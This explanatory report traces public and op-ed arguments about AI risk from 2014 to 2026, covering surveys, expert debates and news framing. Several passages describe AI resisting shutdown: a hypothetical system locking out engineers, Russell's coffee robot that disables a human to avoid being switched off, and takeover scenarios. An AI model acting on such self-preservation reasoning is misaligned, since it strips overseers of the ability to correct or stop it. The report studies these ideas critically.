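# How Public Arguments For and Against AI Risk Have Changed Since 2014

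## What counts as a lay argument about AI risk, and where can it be found?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising speech, translating or making decisions. The worry that such systems might escape human control is nearly as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on the dangers of AI, traces it to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. For decades, mostly specialists and fiction writers discussed it. Since 2014, people have also debated it in newspaper columns, classrooms and debating halls, and pollsters have asked the public about it. Most of the evidence on what people without training in AI think about it comes from the United States and Britain.

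A lay argument is a reason for or against worrying about AI, given by or written for people who do not work on AI. A retired teacher who tells a pollster "they can always pull the plug" is making one. So is an AI researcher who explains the dangers in a Sunday paper, because the readers are lay people. The same researcher's conference paper is not a lay argument. This report calls a lay argument that AI risk is small, distant or already under control a "reassurance".

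Lay arguments are short, which makes them harder to interpret than they look. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, many of them with AI experts. The typical chain of reasoning had five premises, and 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Survey respondents have only a line or two, so they leave far more unstated. For example, someone who writes "They can always pull the plug" assumes that somebody will notice the trouble in time and that whoever can pull the plug will want to.

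Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. An AI system that seized power and kept the survivors permanently helpless would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity had not gone extinct. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) deliberately counted permanent stagnation and a badly flawed future alongside extinction, and observed that most discussion dealt with extinction alone. Lay discussion still focuses mostly on extinction; pollsters in 2026, for example, asked Americans about the destruction of humanity and about threats to human survival.

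Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. The same system could draft a contract and plan a bridge, both to a professional standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems from 0% to 100% against a well-educated adult, using the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. Superintelligence is AI that is much more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, such as a system that could plan better than any military staff and do better research than any university. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found almost nothing about AGI. The largest group of studies asked about "AI" in general, which respondents may take to mean anything from a spam filter to the Terminator.

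People often confuse two ways AI could do harm. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it, as when a system told to keep a network running locks out the engineers who try to shut it down. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, as when a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to empty her father's bank account. Specialists tend to reserve "loss of control" for the worst cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it only for situations where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and separately treats a slower, "passive" version, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control. Americans worry much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans, according to the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on Quinnipiac University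 Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Eight reassurances and seven fears

Most lay arguments about AI risk fit under fifteen headings, though a real letter or survey answer often combines several.

| Kind | Argument | How someone might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | Not yet | "It still makes silly mistakes. There's no need to worry now." |
| Reassurance | Control | "A computer only does what it's programmed to do, and you can switch it off." |
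| Reassurance | Developer competence | "The people who build it will test it before they let it out." |
| Reassurance | Regulation | "The government will bring in rules, as it did for cars and medicines." |
| Reassurance | Other priorities | "Climate change is killing people today. Robots aren't." |
| Reassurance | Science fiction | "You've been watching too many films." |
| Reassurance | Benefits outweigh harms | "If it cures cancer, it's worth the risk." |
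| Reassurance | Hype | "They say it could end the world because that makes their product sound powerful." |
| Fear | Lost jobs | "There'll be no work left for my children." |
| Fear | Killer robots | "Armies will send out machines that decide for themselves whom to shoot." |
| Fear | Machines turning on people | "Once it's cleverer than us, why would it take our orders?" |
| Fear | Misuse | "Sooner or later a terrorist will use it to make a virus." |
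| Fear | Surveillance | "It will know where I go and who I talk to." |
| Fear | Loss of human skill or contact | "Kids will let it do their thinking, and their friends will be chatbots." |
| Fear | Reckless companies | "They're racing each other for money and nobody is checking the brakes." |

The reassurances have different weaknesses. People who make the not-yet argument concede that a stronger AI might be dangerous, so each new ability that AI acquires weakens their case. The argument also depends on two premises that people seldom state, namely that AI will not become dangerous soon and that there will be time to react when it does. The control argument depends on AI working like older software, whose rules programmers wrote line by line. Most AI models today learn from data instead, and no programmer ever wrote down everything they do.

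Arguments about developer competence and regulation are about whether to trust the people who build and regulate AI. Someone can accept every technical claim about the danger and still feel safe because they trust an AI lab or a government ministry. A scandal can then make them feel unsafe, even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

The science-fiction and hype arguments are about where a warning came from. A warning's origin is a reason to check it but a weak reason to reject it, since a fear can come from a film, or suit the company that voices it, and still be well founded. Some people who call the warnings hype, or who put other problems first, are still worried about AI. Koçak and colleagues, for example, mention advocates of "responsible development" who regard talk of existential risk as a diversion from nearer dangers such as job losses and misinformation.

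"Killer robots" is the most ambiguous term among the fears. People use it for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, for the film image of robots that turn on humanity, or for both.

Several fears about AI directly contradict reassurances about it. One respondent to a British survey described in *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) wrote, "Our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". The respondent rejects both the argument that governments will regulate AI and the argument that its developers are competent.

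Two Cambridge researchers had already drawn up a well-known list of their own. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, went through 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People hope to live far longer (immortality) and fear losing their identity on the way (inhumanity).
- They hope for a life free of work (ease) and fear becoming redundant (obsolescence).
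- They hope that machines will satisfy their desires (gratification) and fear that humans will no longer need one another (alienation).
- They hope for power over others (dominance) and fear that the machines will turn on them (uprising).

Obsolescence, alienation and uprising correspond closely to lay arguments about lost jobs, loss of human contact and machines turning on people, respectively. Dominance fits less well because Cave and Dihal class it as a hope, but when Cave and colleagues described it to 1,078 British adults as AI providing "smarter weapons", 34% felt concerned and 17% excited. Inhumanity rarely appears in lay arguments, and only 13% of the same respondents had come across the idea.

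The bigger difference is that the four pairs include no companies, regulators or criminals, presumably because Cave and Dihal were cataloguing what people imagine about machines. Yet when the British respondents explained in their own words why they felt unable to influence AI, they repeatedly mentioned companies and governments. A hope also differs from a reassurance. The prospect of longer lives has no bearing on whether AI is safe until someone adds that the gain is worth the danger.

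### What each kind of record can show

An op-ed, a signed opinion article in a newspaper, sets out an argument at length and carries a date, so it is a good record of the reasoning used in a given year. But prominent people write most op-eds, and editors choose which to print. A collection of op-eds therefore shows which arguments well-known scientists, executives and politicians thought worth making in public, but not whether readers agreed with them.

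News coverage has the same limitation on a larger scale, because it shows what people were offered rather than what they believed. The two can differ in either direction. Cave and colleagues asked their respondents which of the eight ideas they had heard, in the media or in conversation, and then how likely each was to come true. Some 44% had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, and 30% thought it likely, while 30% had heard about smarter weapons and 42% thought them likely.

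School essays follow their prompt. If an exam board asks whether governments should ban autonomous weapons, a thousand essays on the subject mostly reflect the board's choice of question. The choices pupils make within the prompt, such as which examples they use and which objections they answer, are more informative. In essays written after 2022, a chatbot may have written part of the text.

Debating contests are even stranger as evidence, because the organisers assign the sides. A speech for a motion is therefore no sign that the speaker believes it, and the balance between the two sides is fixed in advance. But contests do preserve arguments that practised speakers expect to persuade an audience.

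Open-ended responses, meaning survey answers in the respondent's own words, come closest to the reasons of ordinary people. Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, and 36 wrote little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy". A list of ready-made options would probably have missed that. But people may not know why they believe what they believe. Someone may dislike AI first and find a reason when the pollster asks for one. Koçak and colleagues similarly warn that the reasoning their podcast guests state may not match the private reasoning behind their opinions. The question also affects the answers. If a survey asks whether AI deserves the same priority as nuclear war, many people will write about nuclear war. To count the answers, researchers then have to sort them into themes, a step known as coding,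 and a vague answer can fit two themes or none.

Polls with fixed answers give numbers that another pollster can try to reproduce years later. But they measure agreement with statements a researcher wrote, so they can't detect a worry the questionnaire leaves out. Even a long questionnaire can miss worries. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 statements about the next decade, ranging from AI creating jobs to AI perceiving humans as a threat, and had each of 1,100 Germans rate a random 15 of them. A statement's wording can also combine two fears. Cave and colleagues concede that their statement about obsolescence, meant to be about jobs, also mentioned relationships and socialising, and so overlapped with alienation.

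No single dataset covers 2014 to 2026. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues collected, more than half appeared in 2023 or 2024. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and 3.2% on analysis of news media. The United States accounted for 28.3% of the studies, with Germany and Britain next at under 10% each. There is even less research on how lay audiences weigh existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk to help fill that gap.

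Any account of the trend therefore has to combine sources, relying more on op-eds and news for the early years and more on survey answers for the later ones. If the op-eds of 2015 focus on superintelligence and the survey answers of 2023 focus on jobs, the arguments may have changed, or the two sources may just record the views of different people. Comparisons within one kind of source are more reliable, and comparisons of answers to an identically worded question are the most reliable.

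### Timeline

- **July 2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that AI far more capable than humans would be hard to control and could take over the world.
- **January 2015:** The physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts sign an open letter calling for research on AI's effects on society.
- **End of 2022:** The company OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT. From then on, as the British research institute NatCen points out, people deal with AI directly.
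- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.
- **May 2023:** Hundreds of experts and public figures, among them the leaders of several AI companies, sign a one-sentence statement that sets the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
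- **September 2025:** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which becomes a bestseller.
- **Mid-September 2026:** About two-thirds of Americans see a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).
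- **30 September 2026:** Quinnipiac University Poll puts the share of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival at 73%.

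## How have op-eds argued about AI risk since 2014?

Opinion writers have argued about AI risk in two periods. The first ran from 2014 to about 2019, when the systems they argued about were hypothetical and most readers had used no AI more capable than a phone assistant. The second began in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and was still going in late 2026. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, took part in both.

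### Famous names and a demon

In May 2014, three physicists and Russell used a new Johnny Depp film to warn about AI. Writing in the Independent, a British newspaper, Hawking and colleagues (2014) said in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They argued that no law of nature stops anyone from arranging particles into something that computes better than a human brain. A machine smarter than its designers could repeatedly redesign itself until it was outwitting financial markets and political leaders. They distinguished this prospect from nearer problems such as autonomous weapons and economic upheaval, writing that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

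This gives a reason to think such a machine is possible, but Hawking and colleagues said much less about how likely it is or how soon it might arrive. On timing, they argued by analogy that if aliens told us they would land in a few decades, we would not simply wait for them. The analogy assumes that the machine is coming, which was the point in dispute.

That October Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat, and that developing it was like summoning a demon. Musk added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, but he can't (Kedmey 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). The comparison illustrates overconfidence but gives no reason to expect AI to behave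 like a demon. Musk concluded that there should be "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level", which a Cambridge research centre quoted in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. Many people now cite regulation as a reason not to worry about AI, whereas Musk was calling for it because he was worried.

Critics noticed that Hawking and Musk were famous but did not do AI research. A sceptic's blog post, *The Future Threat of AI* (2014), attributed the fuss to their fame and expected it to distract the media for a day or two. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a more useful reply on the World Economic Forum's website, drew on a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. They strongly expected that machines would be able to do most human professions some time this century, but found it very difficult to say when. Their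 answers counted against both the view that such machines were imminent and the view that they were a fantasy.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known version of the not-yet argument in a February 2015 interview, *The case against killer robots*. Ng explained that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, he said, Mars might be crowded and polluted, and people might be dying there, but nobody could do anything productive about it today.

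Ng thought human-level AI was remote because translation programs, though trained on more English and Chinese than a person could read in a lifetime, still translated far worse than people did. He concluded that AI would need substantially different algorithms. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, similarly argued that the Go-playing program AlphaGo had learned from 30 million positions, far more data than a student has when revising for an exam. Ng also saw no path from existing software to consciousness, which he seems to have treated as a condition for turning evil. He did consider unemployment a serious danger. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) reported hearing him make both points at a conference a year later.

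Russell answered the Mars comparison in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He suggested that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there, because companies were already spending heavily to reach human-level AI.

In 2016, Etzioni surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, about when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni concluded from this, in *MIT Technology Review*, that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

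In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) mainly objected that Etzioni's survey had not asked about threats to humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", which Etzioni counted as a sign of complacency because he considered 25 years to be beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the same logic would justify ignoring climate change. They also pointed to Bostrom's survey of highly cited AI researchers, which did ask about consequences. More than half of its respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. Dafoe and Russell added that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

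Etzioni replied that scientists should assess the risk from data, which the article had supplied, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom. He had a point about the media, since almost nobody held the view in headlines about an imminent takeover. But Dafoe and Russell were right about the inference, because a distant date is a reason for calm only if we can prepare in the time that remains. The survey had no question about preparation time either.

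### Intelligence without ambition

Another reassuring argument from the same years was that intelligent machines need not have human-like motives, however soon they arrived. Etzioni complained in a 2014 op-ed that the dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy", as if a clever computer would inevitably form its own goals. In *AI Will Make Us Smart And Robots Afraid* (2015), the science journalist Alun Anderson argued that human intelligence evolved alongside deceit and score-keeping because our ancestors lived in large, competitive groups. A machine with a different history need not share those habits, so Anderson thought people should worry instead about who would own AI.

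Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the fullest case that AI would not seek to dominate humans in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that intelligence is a means of reaching goals, not a source of them, and that it no more makes an animal want to dominate others than horns do. Their example was orangutans, which are intelligent and mostly solitary, and whose females do not seek dominance. They also argued that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so AI would have no such instinct unless somebody built one in. They expected AI to cause job losses and new kinds of warfare, but with the robots still under human command.

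Russell's reply, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a capable machine the same reasons to stay switched on and gain power. He described a toy mathematical model in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, leaving the human alone earns 0.99 on average, while pressing the button earns 1. The robot therefore presses the button, and would still press it if the chance were one in a million. It does this without any instinct for survival or power, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

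Zador objected that pressing the button would have a downside in the real world. If attacking the human carried a 5% chance of retaliation that stopped the robot, the attack would earn an expected reward of 0.95, and leaving the human alone would be better. This is a fair point about weak robots, but it becomes weaker as the robot gets better at avoiding retaliation. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch, but Russell saw that as another reason to be afraid.

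LeCun instead argued that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, just as nobody builds a car without brakes, and that a second machine could police the first. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell replied that capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions, and had found out only afterwards. Both sides accepted that a badly specified goal could be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether engineers would get the goal right. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, also expected that they would. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who summarised the exchange, suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not.

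Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports that Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist, and two colleagues think AI systems able to evolve could be dangerous long before they reach human level. If AI systems can copy themselves with variation, and some copies last longer than others, selection could give them the drive to survive that LeCun and Zador said AI lacked.

### The corporation as the real monster

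The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang agreed that the feared superintelligence was implausible and asked why technologists believed in it so easily. His BuzzFeed News essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) took up Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought that an AI that pursues one aim, grows exponentially and crushes its rivals without considering whether it should resembled a technology start-up. He argued that executives imagine superintelligence as unrestrained capitalism because that is what they practise. He was far more concerned about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence.

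The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on the blog Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), that corporations do resemble superintelligent machines, but that the resemblance proves nothing. He said they look alike because both would pursue a narrow goal at the expense of other things people value. He pointed out that fusion reactors resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion reactors are impossible. Alexander also disputed the history, saying that the worry came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that Hawking endorsed it before the Silicon Valley billionaires did.

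Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, and that Chiang was using AI to write about capitalism. The essay gives some support to both readings. Chiang did say that the doomsayers' fears do not reflect a real threat, but he spent only a few lines on reasons, such as AlphaGo Zero's uselessness for physical tasks. He made a direct argument later in the New Yorker, where he questioned whether a program could keep designing better versions of itself, as Olsen describes in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

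The essay's view that the threat comes from AI's owners lasted. Joseph Jones, a media scholar at West Virginia University, was still making that case in *AI doesn't threaten humanity. Its owners do* (2024). A reader can accept that AI's owners are a threat and also fear superintelligence, because reckless owners would not make a machine they cannot control any safer.

### Spring 2023

ChatGPT shifted the argument from hypothetical machines to products. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter calling for a six-month pause, whereas Hawking and colleagues had asked for more research. The letter's signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, asked whether people should let machines flood the news with falsehoods, automate fulfilling jobs, or develop minds that might replace humanity. They described companies in an out-of-control race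 to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the problem for two decades, refused to sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was too short. He argued in *Time* that current AI systems consisted of enormous arrays of numbers that nobody could interpret, so nobody knew how to make them care about people. A superhuman AI that did not care about people would use the matter they are made of for something else. People would lose any conflict with it, and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake and try again. He concluded that building such a system under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and wrote that countries should be willing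 to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Critics accused Yudkowsky of advocating violence, and some said he had proposed nuclear strikes. He answered in two addenda that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that asking allies to accept some risk of another country's nuclear retaliation is different from proposing to use nuclear weapons first. The most doubtful step in his argument for the danger is from "nobody knows how to make AI care" to near-certain death. That conclusion requires that safety research fail, that the first dangerous system be powerful enough to defeat humanity outright, and that no weaker system give a useful warning. Yudkowsky defends these claims, but a reader could reject one of them and still think the risk is far too high.

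In the article, Yudkowsky also said he had heard from friends that when outsiders first learned about extinction risk, they tended to respond that maybe nobody should build AGI. He thought this was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. It gave no reasoning and was persuasive because of who had signed it. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. In 2016 Etzioni had used expert opinion to reassure the public. That was much harder after May 2023, although LeCun still disagreed and no leaders from Meta, his employer, were on the list.

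### Present harms first

Within days of the pause letter, the linguist Emily Bender told Marketplace in *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023) that people should worry more about the harm AI was already causing. The drafters had cited her work in support of the letter, whose first footnote opens with a paper she co-wrote on the dangers of large language models.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna set out their case that August in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on that over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argued that language models produce fluent text without any understanding or ability to reason, and that all-powerful machines going rogue are therefore a fantasy. They also argued that AI companies talk about extinction to draw regulators' attention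 away from the damage the companies are doing now.

The other-priorities argument is strongest where attention is scarce. A legislature may pass only one AI law in a session, and a law about hypothetical systems does nothing for someone the police arrested because of a faulty face match. But Hanna and Bender assumed that these concerns compete, and the two often don't. The Center for AI Safety said in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people already feel. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice jointly called for three US policies meant to address current and future harms together. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 went further, with warnings about replaced workers and unaccountable power that were similar to Chiang's.

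### The danger of going slowly

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Many of its arguments were familiar. Andreessen wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come to life than a toaster will. He attributed the warnings to an alliance of "Baptists", who sincerely believed in the danger, and "bootleggers", executives who would profit from rules that shut out smaller rivals. (The labels go back to American Prohibition, when preachers and smugglers both gained from the ban on alcohol.) The newer argument was that caution is itself the danger. Andreessen thought the greatest risk was that China would come to dominate AI, and urged American companies to build as fast as they could. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he added that slowing AI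 down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

Delaying AI could lead to deaths. If AI would cure a disease in 2030 and a pause moves the cure to 2032, people die in between. Dafoe and Russell had answered a cruder version of this argument in 2016, when they observed that nobody accuses engineers who study reactor meltdowns of forgetting the benefits of cheap electricity. Whether a pause would save more lives than it loses depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the delay would reduce that likelihood, which Andreessen treated as zero. His argument about China also depends on the likelihood of catastrophe. Yudkowsky had called superintelligence a technology with "no true owner", and if that is correct, winning the race gives the winner nothing, so the case for racing works only for someone who already believes people can control AI.

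Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restarted the dispute in September 2025. In the Atlantic, the science writer Adam Becker attacked it under the headline *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying*, applying the hype argument to people whom nobody suspects of selling AI. In Vox, the journalist Sigal Samuel objected to the book's certainty. Her article, *"AI will kill everyone" is not an argument. It's a worldview*, compared the book with the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology". They expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt even excellent tools slowly and people keep control along the way. Their argument resembles the not-yet argument, but rapid progress in AI wouldn't necessarily refute it, because it concerns how fast society changes and doesn't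 predict that AI will stay weak.

People warning about AI had meanwhile raised their demands. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, also from September 2025, called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

### Has "not yet" expired?

By April 2023, Ng's comparison of AI fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars was already embarrassing, and a blogger mocked it in a post titled *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*. The title doesn't show whether Ng was wrong, but sceptics of the first period named particular things that AI could not do, and those claims can be checked.

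Etzioni told Inverse that AI systems routinely failed an eighth-grade science exam, which American pupils take at about 13. In 2019 Aristo, a program from his own institute, scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions of such an exam, as Clark and colleagues reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*. Etzioni later proposed "canaries", early signs that human-level AI might be approaching, named after the birds that warned miners of gas. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists them: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human.

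Self-driving cars have partly arrived. Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). But California barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure. The warning sign about learning problems looks more worrying. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. That proof makes it hard to maintain Hanna and Bender's 2023 claim that language models cannot reason.

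So the premise that AI is too weak to worry about has failed, at least in the form that ordinary readers met it. However, none of Etzioni's respondents expected superintelligence within 10 years, and they were right. AI in late 2026 is still worse than people at plenty of mental work. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested models on choosing the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. LeCun continues to stress the limits of mainstream methods, most recently in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview with the technologist James Manyika. Greater ability also doesn't by itself make AI dangerous. A program can prove theorems without wanting anything, so better theorem proving doesn't refute LeCun and Zador's argument.

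The premise that there will be time to react has held up less well than the sceptics' dates. Ng was talking about centuries, while someone who says "not yet" in 2026 is talking about years. Etzioni thought that the first warning signs would leave ample time to design off-switches and agree on limits. One reader of his list sensibly argued in his favour that anyone who puts AI doctors and driverless cars into service must first have solved some safety problems. Nobody has established whether those solutions carry over to much more capable systems.

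### Who gains from the warnings?

The argument that AI risk warnings serve as hype has held up better. In 2023 New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* pointed out that Musk had backed the institute behind the pause letter. Within four months of the letter, Musk had announced his own AI company. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement and kept building AI. Such warnings can attract investors, and they do the companies no harm if no restriction follows. Bender was still making this argument in January 2026, when the UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* quoted her as saying that what companies mean by AI is "venture capitalists, please give us money".

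The suspicion that warnings about AI are marketing for AI companies doesn't fit everyone who gives them. Hawking had no AI company to promote, and neither did the professors of climate science and pandemics who signed the 2023 statement. Russell and Bengio built their careers in universities. Academics do have interests of their own, such as grants, book sales and attention, but those are weaker motives, and many other opinions would serve them equally well. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut the industry down, so his warnings are unlikely to be advertising for it. The suspicion also doesn't follow political lines. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI, capitalism and the x-risk*, which appeared in a socialist magazine, takes extinction seriously and argues that the left is giving up a chance to shape the technology by ignoring it.

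Some people who dismissed AI risk also had a financial interest in AI. Ng worked for Baidu and LeCun for Facebook when they told the public not to worry, and Andreessen's firm makes money if AI grows quickly. Chiang argued in 2017 that if warnings about superintelligence were a ploy to distract people from what technology companies were doing, Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest ones. Zuckerberg was complacent, so Chiang concluded that the fears were probably sincere.

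A company's warning is better judged by what the company gives up. Two such warnings appeared on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI do what people intend). Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026).

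Amodei's announcement is a substantive commitment, because delaying a flagship product costs money, but its effect would be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Altman and Brockman's plan would cost OpenAI more if it took effect, but it binds nobody until competitors agree, and the companies already disagree about how to measure capabilities. OpenAI suggested scoring models on how well they predict text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that such a score misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game.

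## How has news coverage framed AI risk?

Unlike op-ed writers, news reporters mostly don't set out to persuade, but they still choose what to stress. A reader who sees fifty stories about cheating in exams and one about extinction may think cheating is the greater danger. Since 2016, researchers have sorted tens of thousands of news articles to find out which dangers journalists stress. They have found a lot of coverage of bias, jobs, privacy and fraud, and little of human extinction. The researchers seem to disagree about whether the press has been too excited about AI or too frightened of it.

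### How researchers measure a frame

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a text selects and stresses. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) distinguishes a frame from a topic, which is what an article is about. For example, the topic of a story about a robot surgeon is medicine, but a journalist can frame the story around lives saved or patients at risk.

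To measure frames, researchers write rules, apply them to every article, and have at least two people code the same sample to check that they agree. The results depend heavily on the rules. For example, a coder who asks whether an article stresses AI's benefits or its costs would choose benefits for the invented headline "Doctors warn that patients will die if hospitals delay cancer-spotting AI", because the danger comes from not using the AI. A program that searches for words associated with danger would find "warn" and choose danger. Over thousands of articles, two teams that applied these rules correctly could disagree about whether the press was enthusiastic or alarmed.

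### From 1986 to the eve of ChatGPT

The longest record comes from a single newspaper, the New York Times. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million of its articles, published from January 1986 to mid-2016, and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated how optimistic each paragraph was about AI's future and marked any hopes and concerns it expressed. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Concern about jobs rose sharply towards the end, while complaints that the field was making too little progress became rarer after peaking in 1988.

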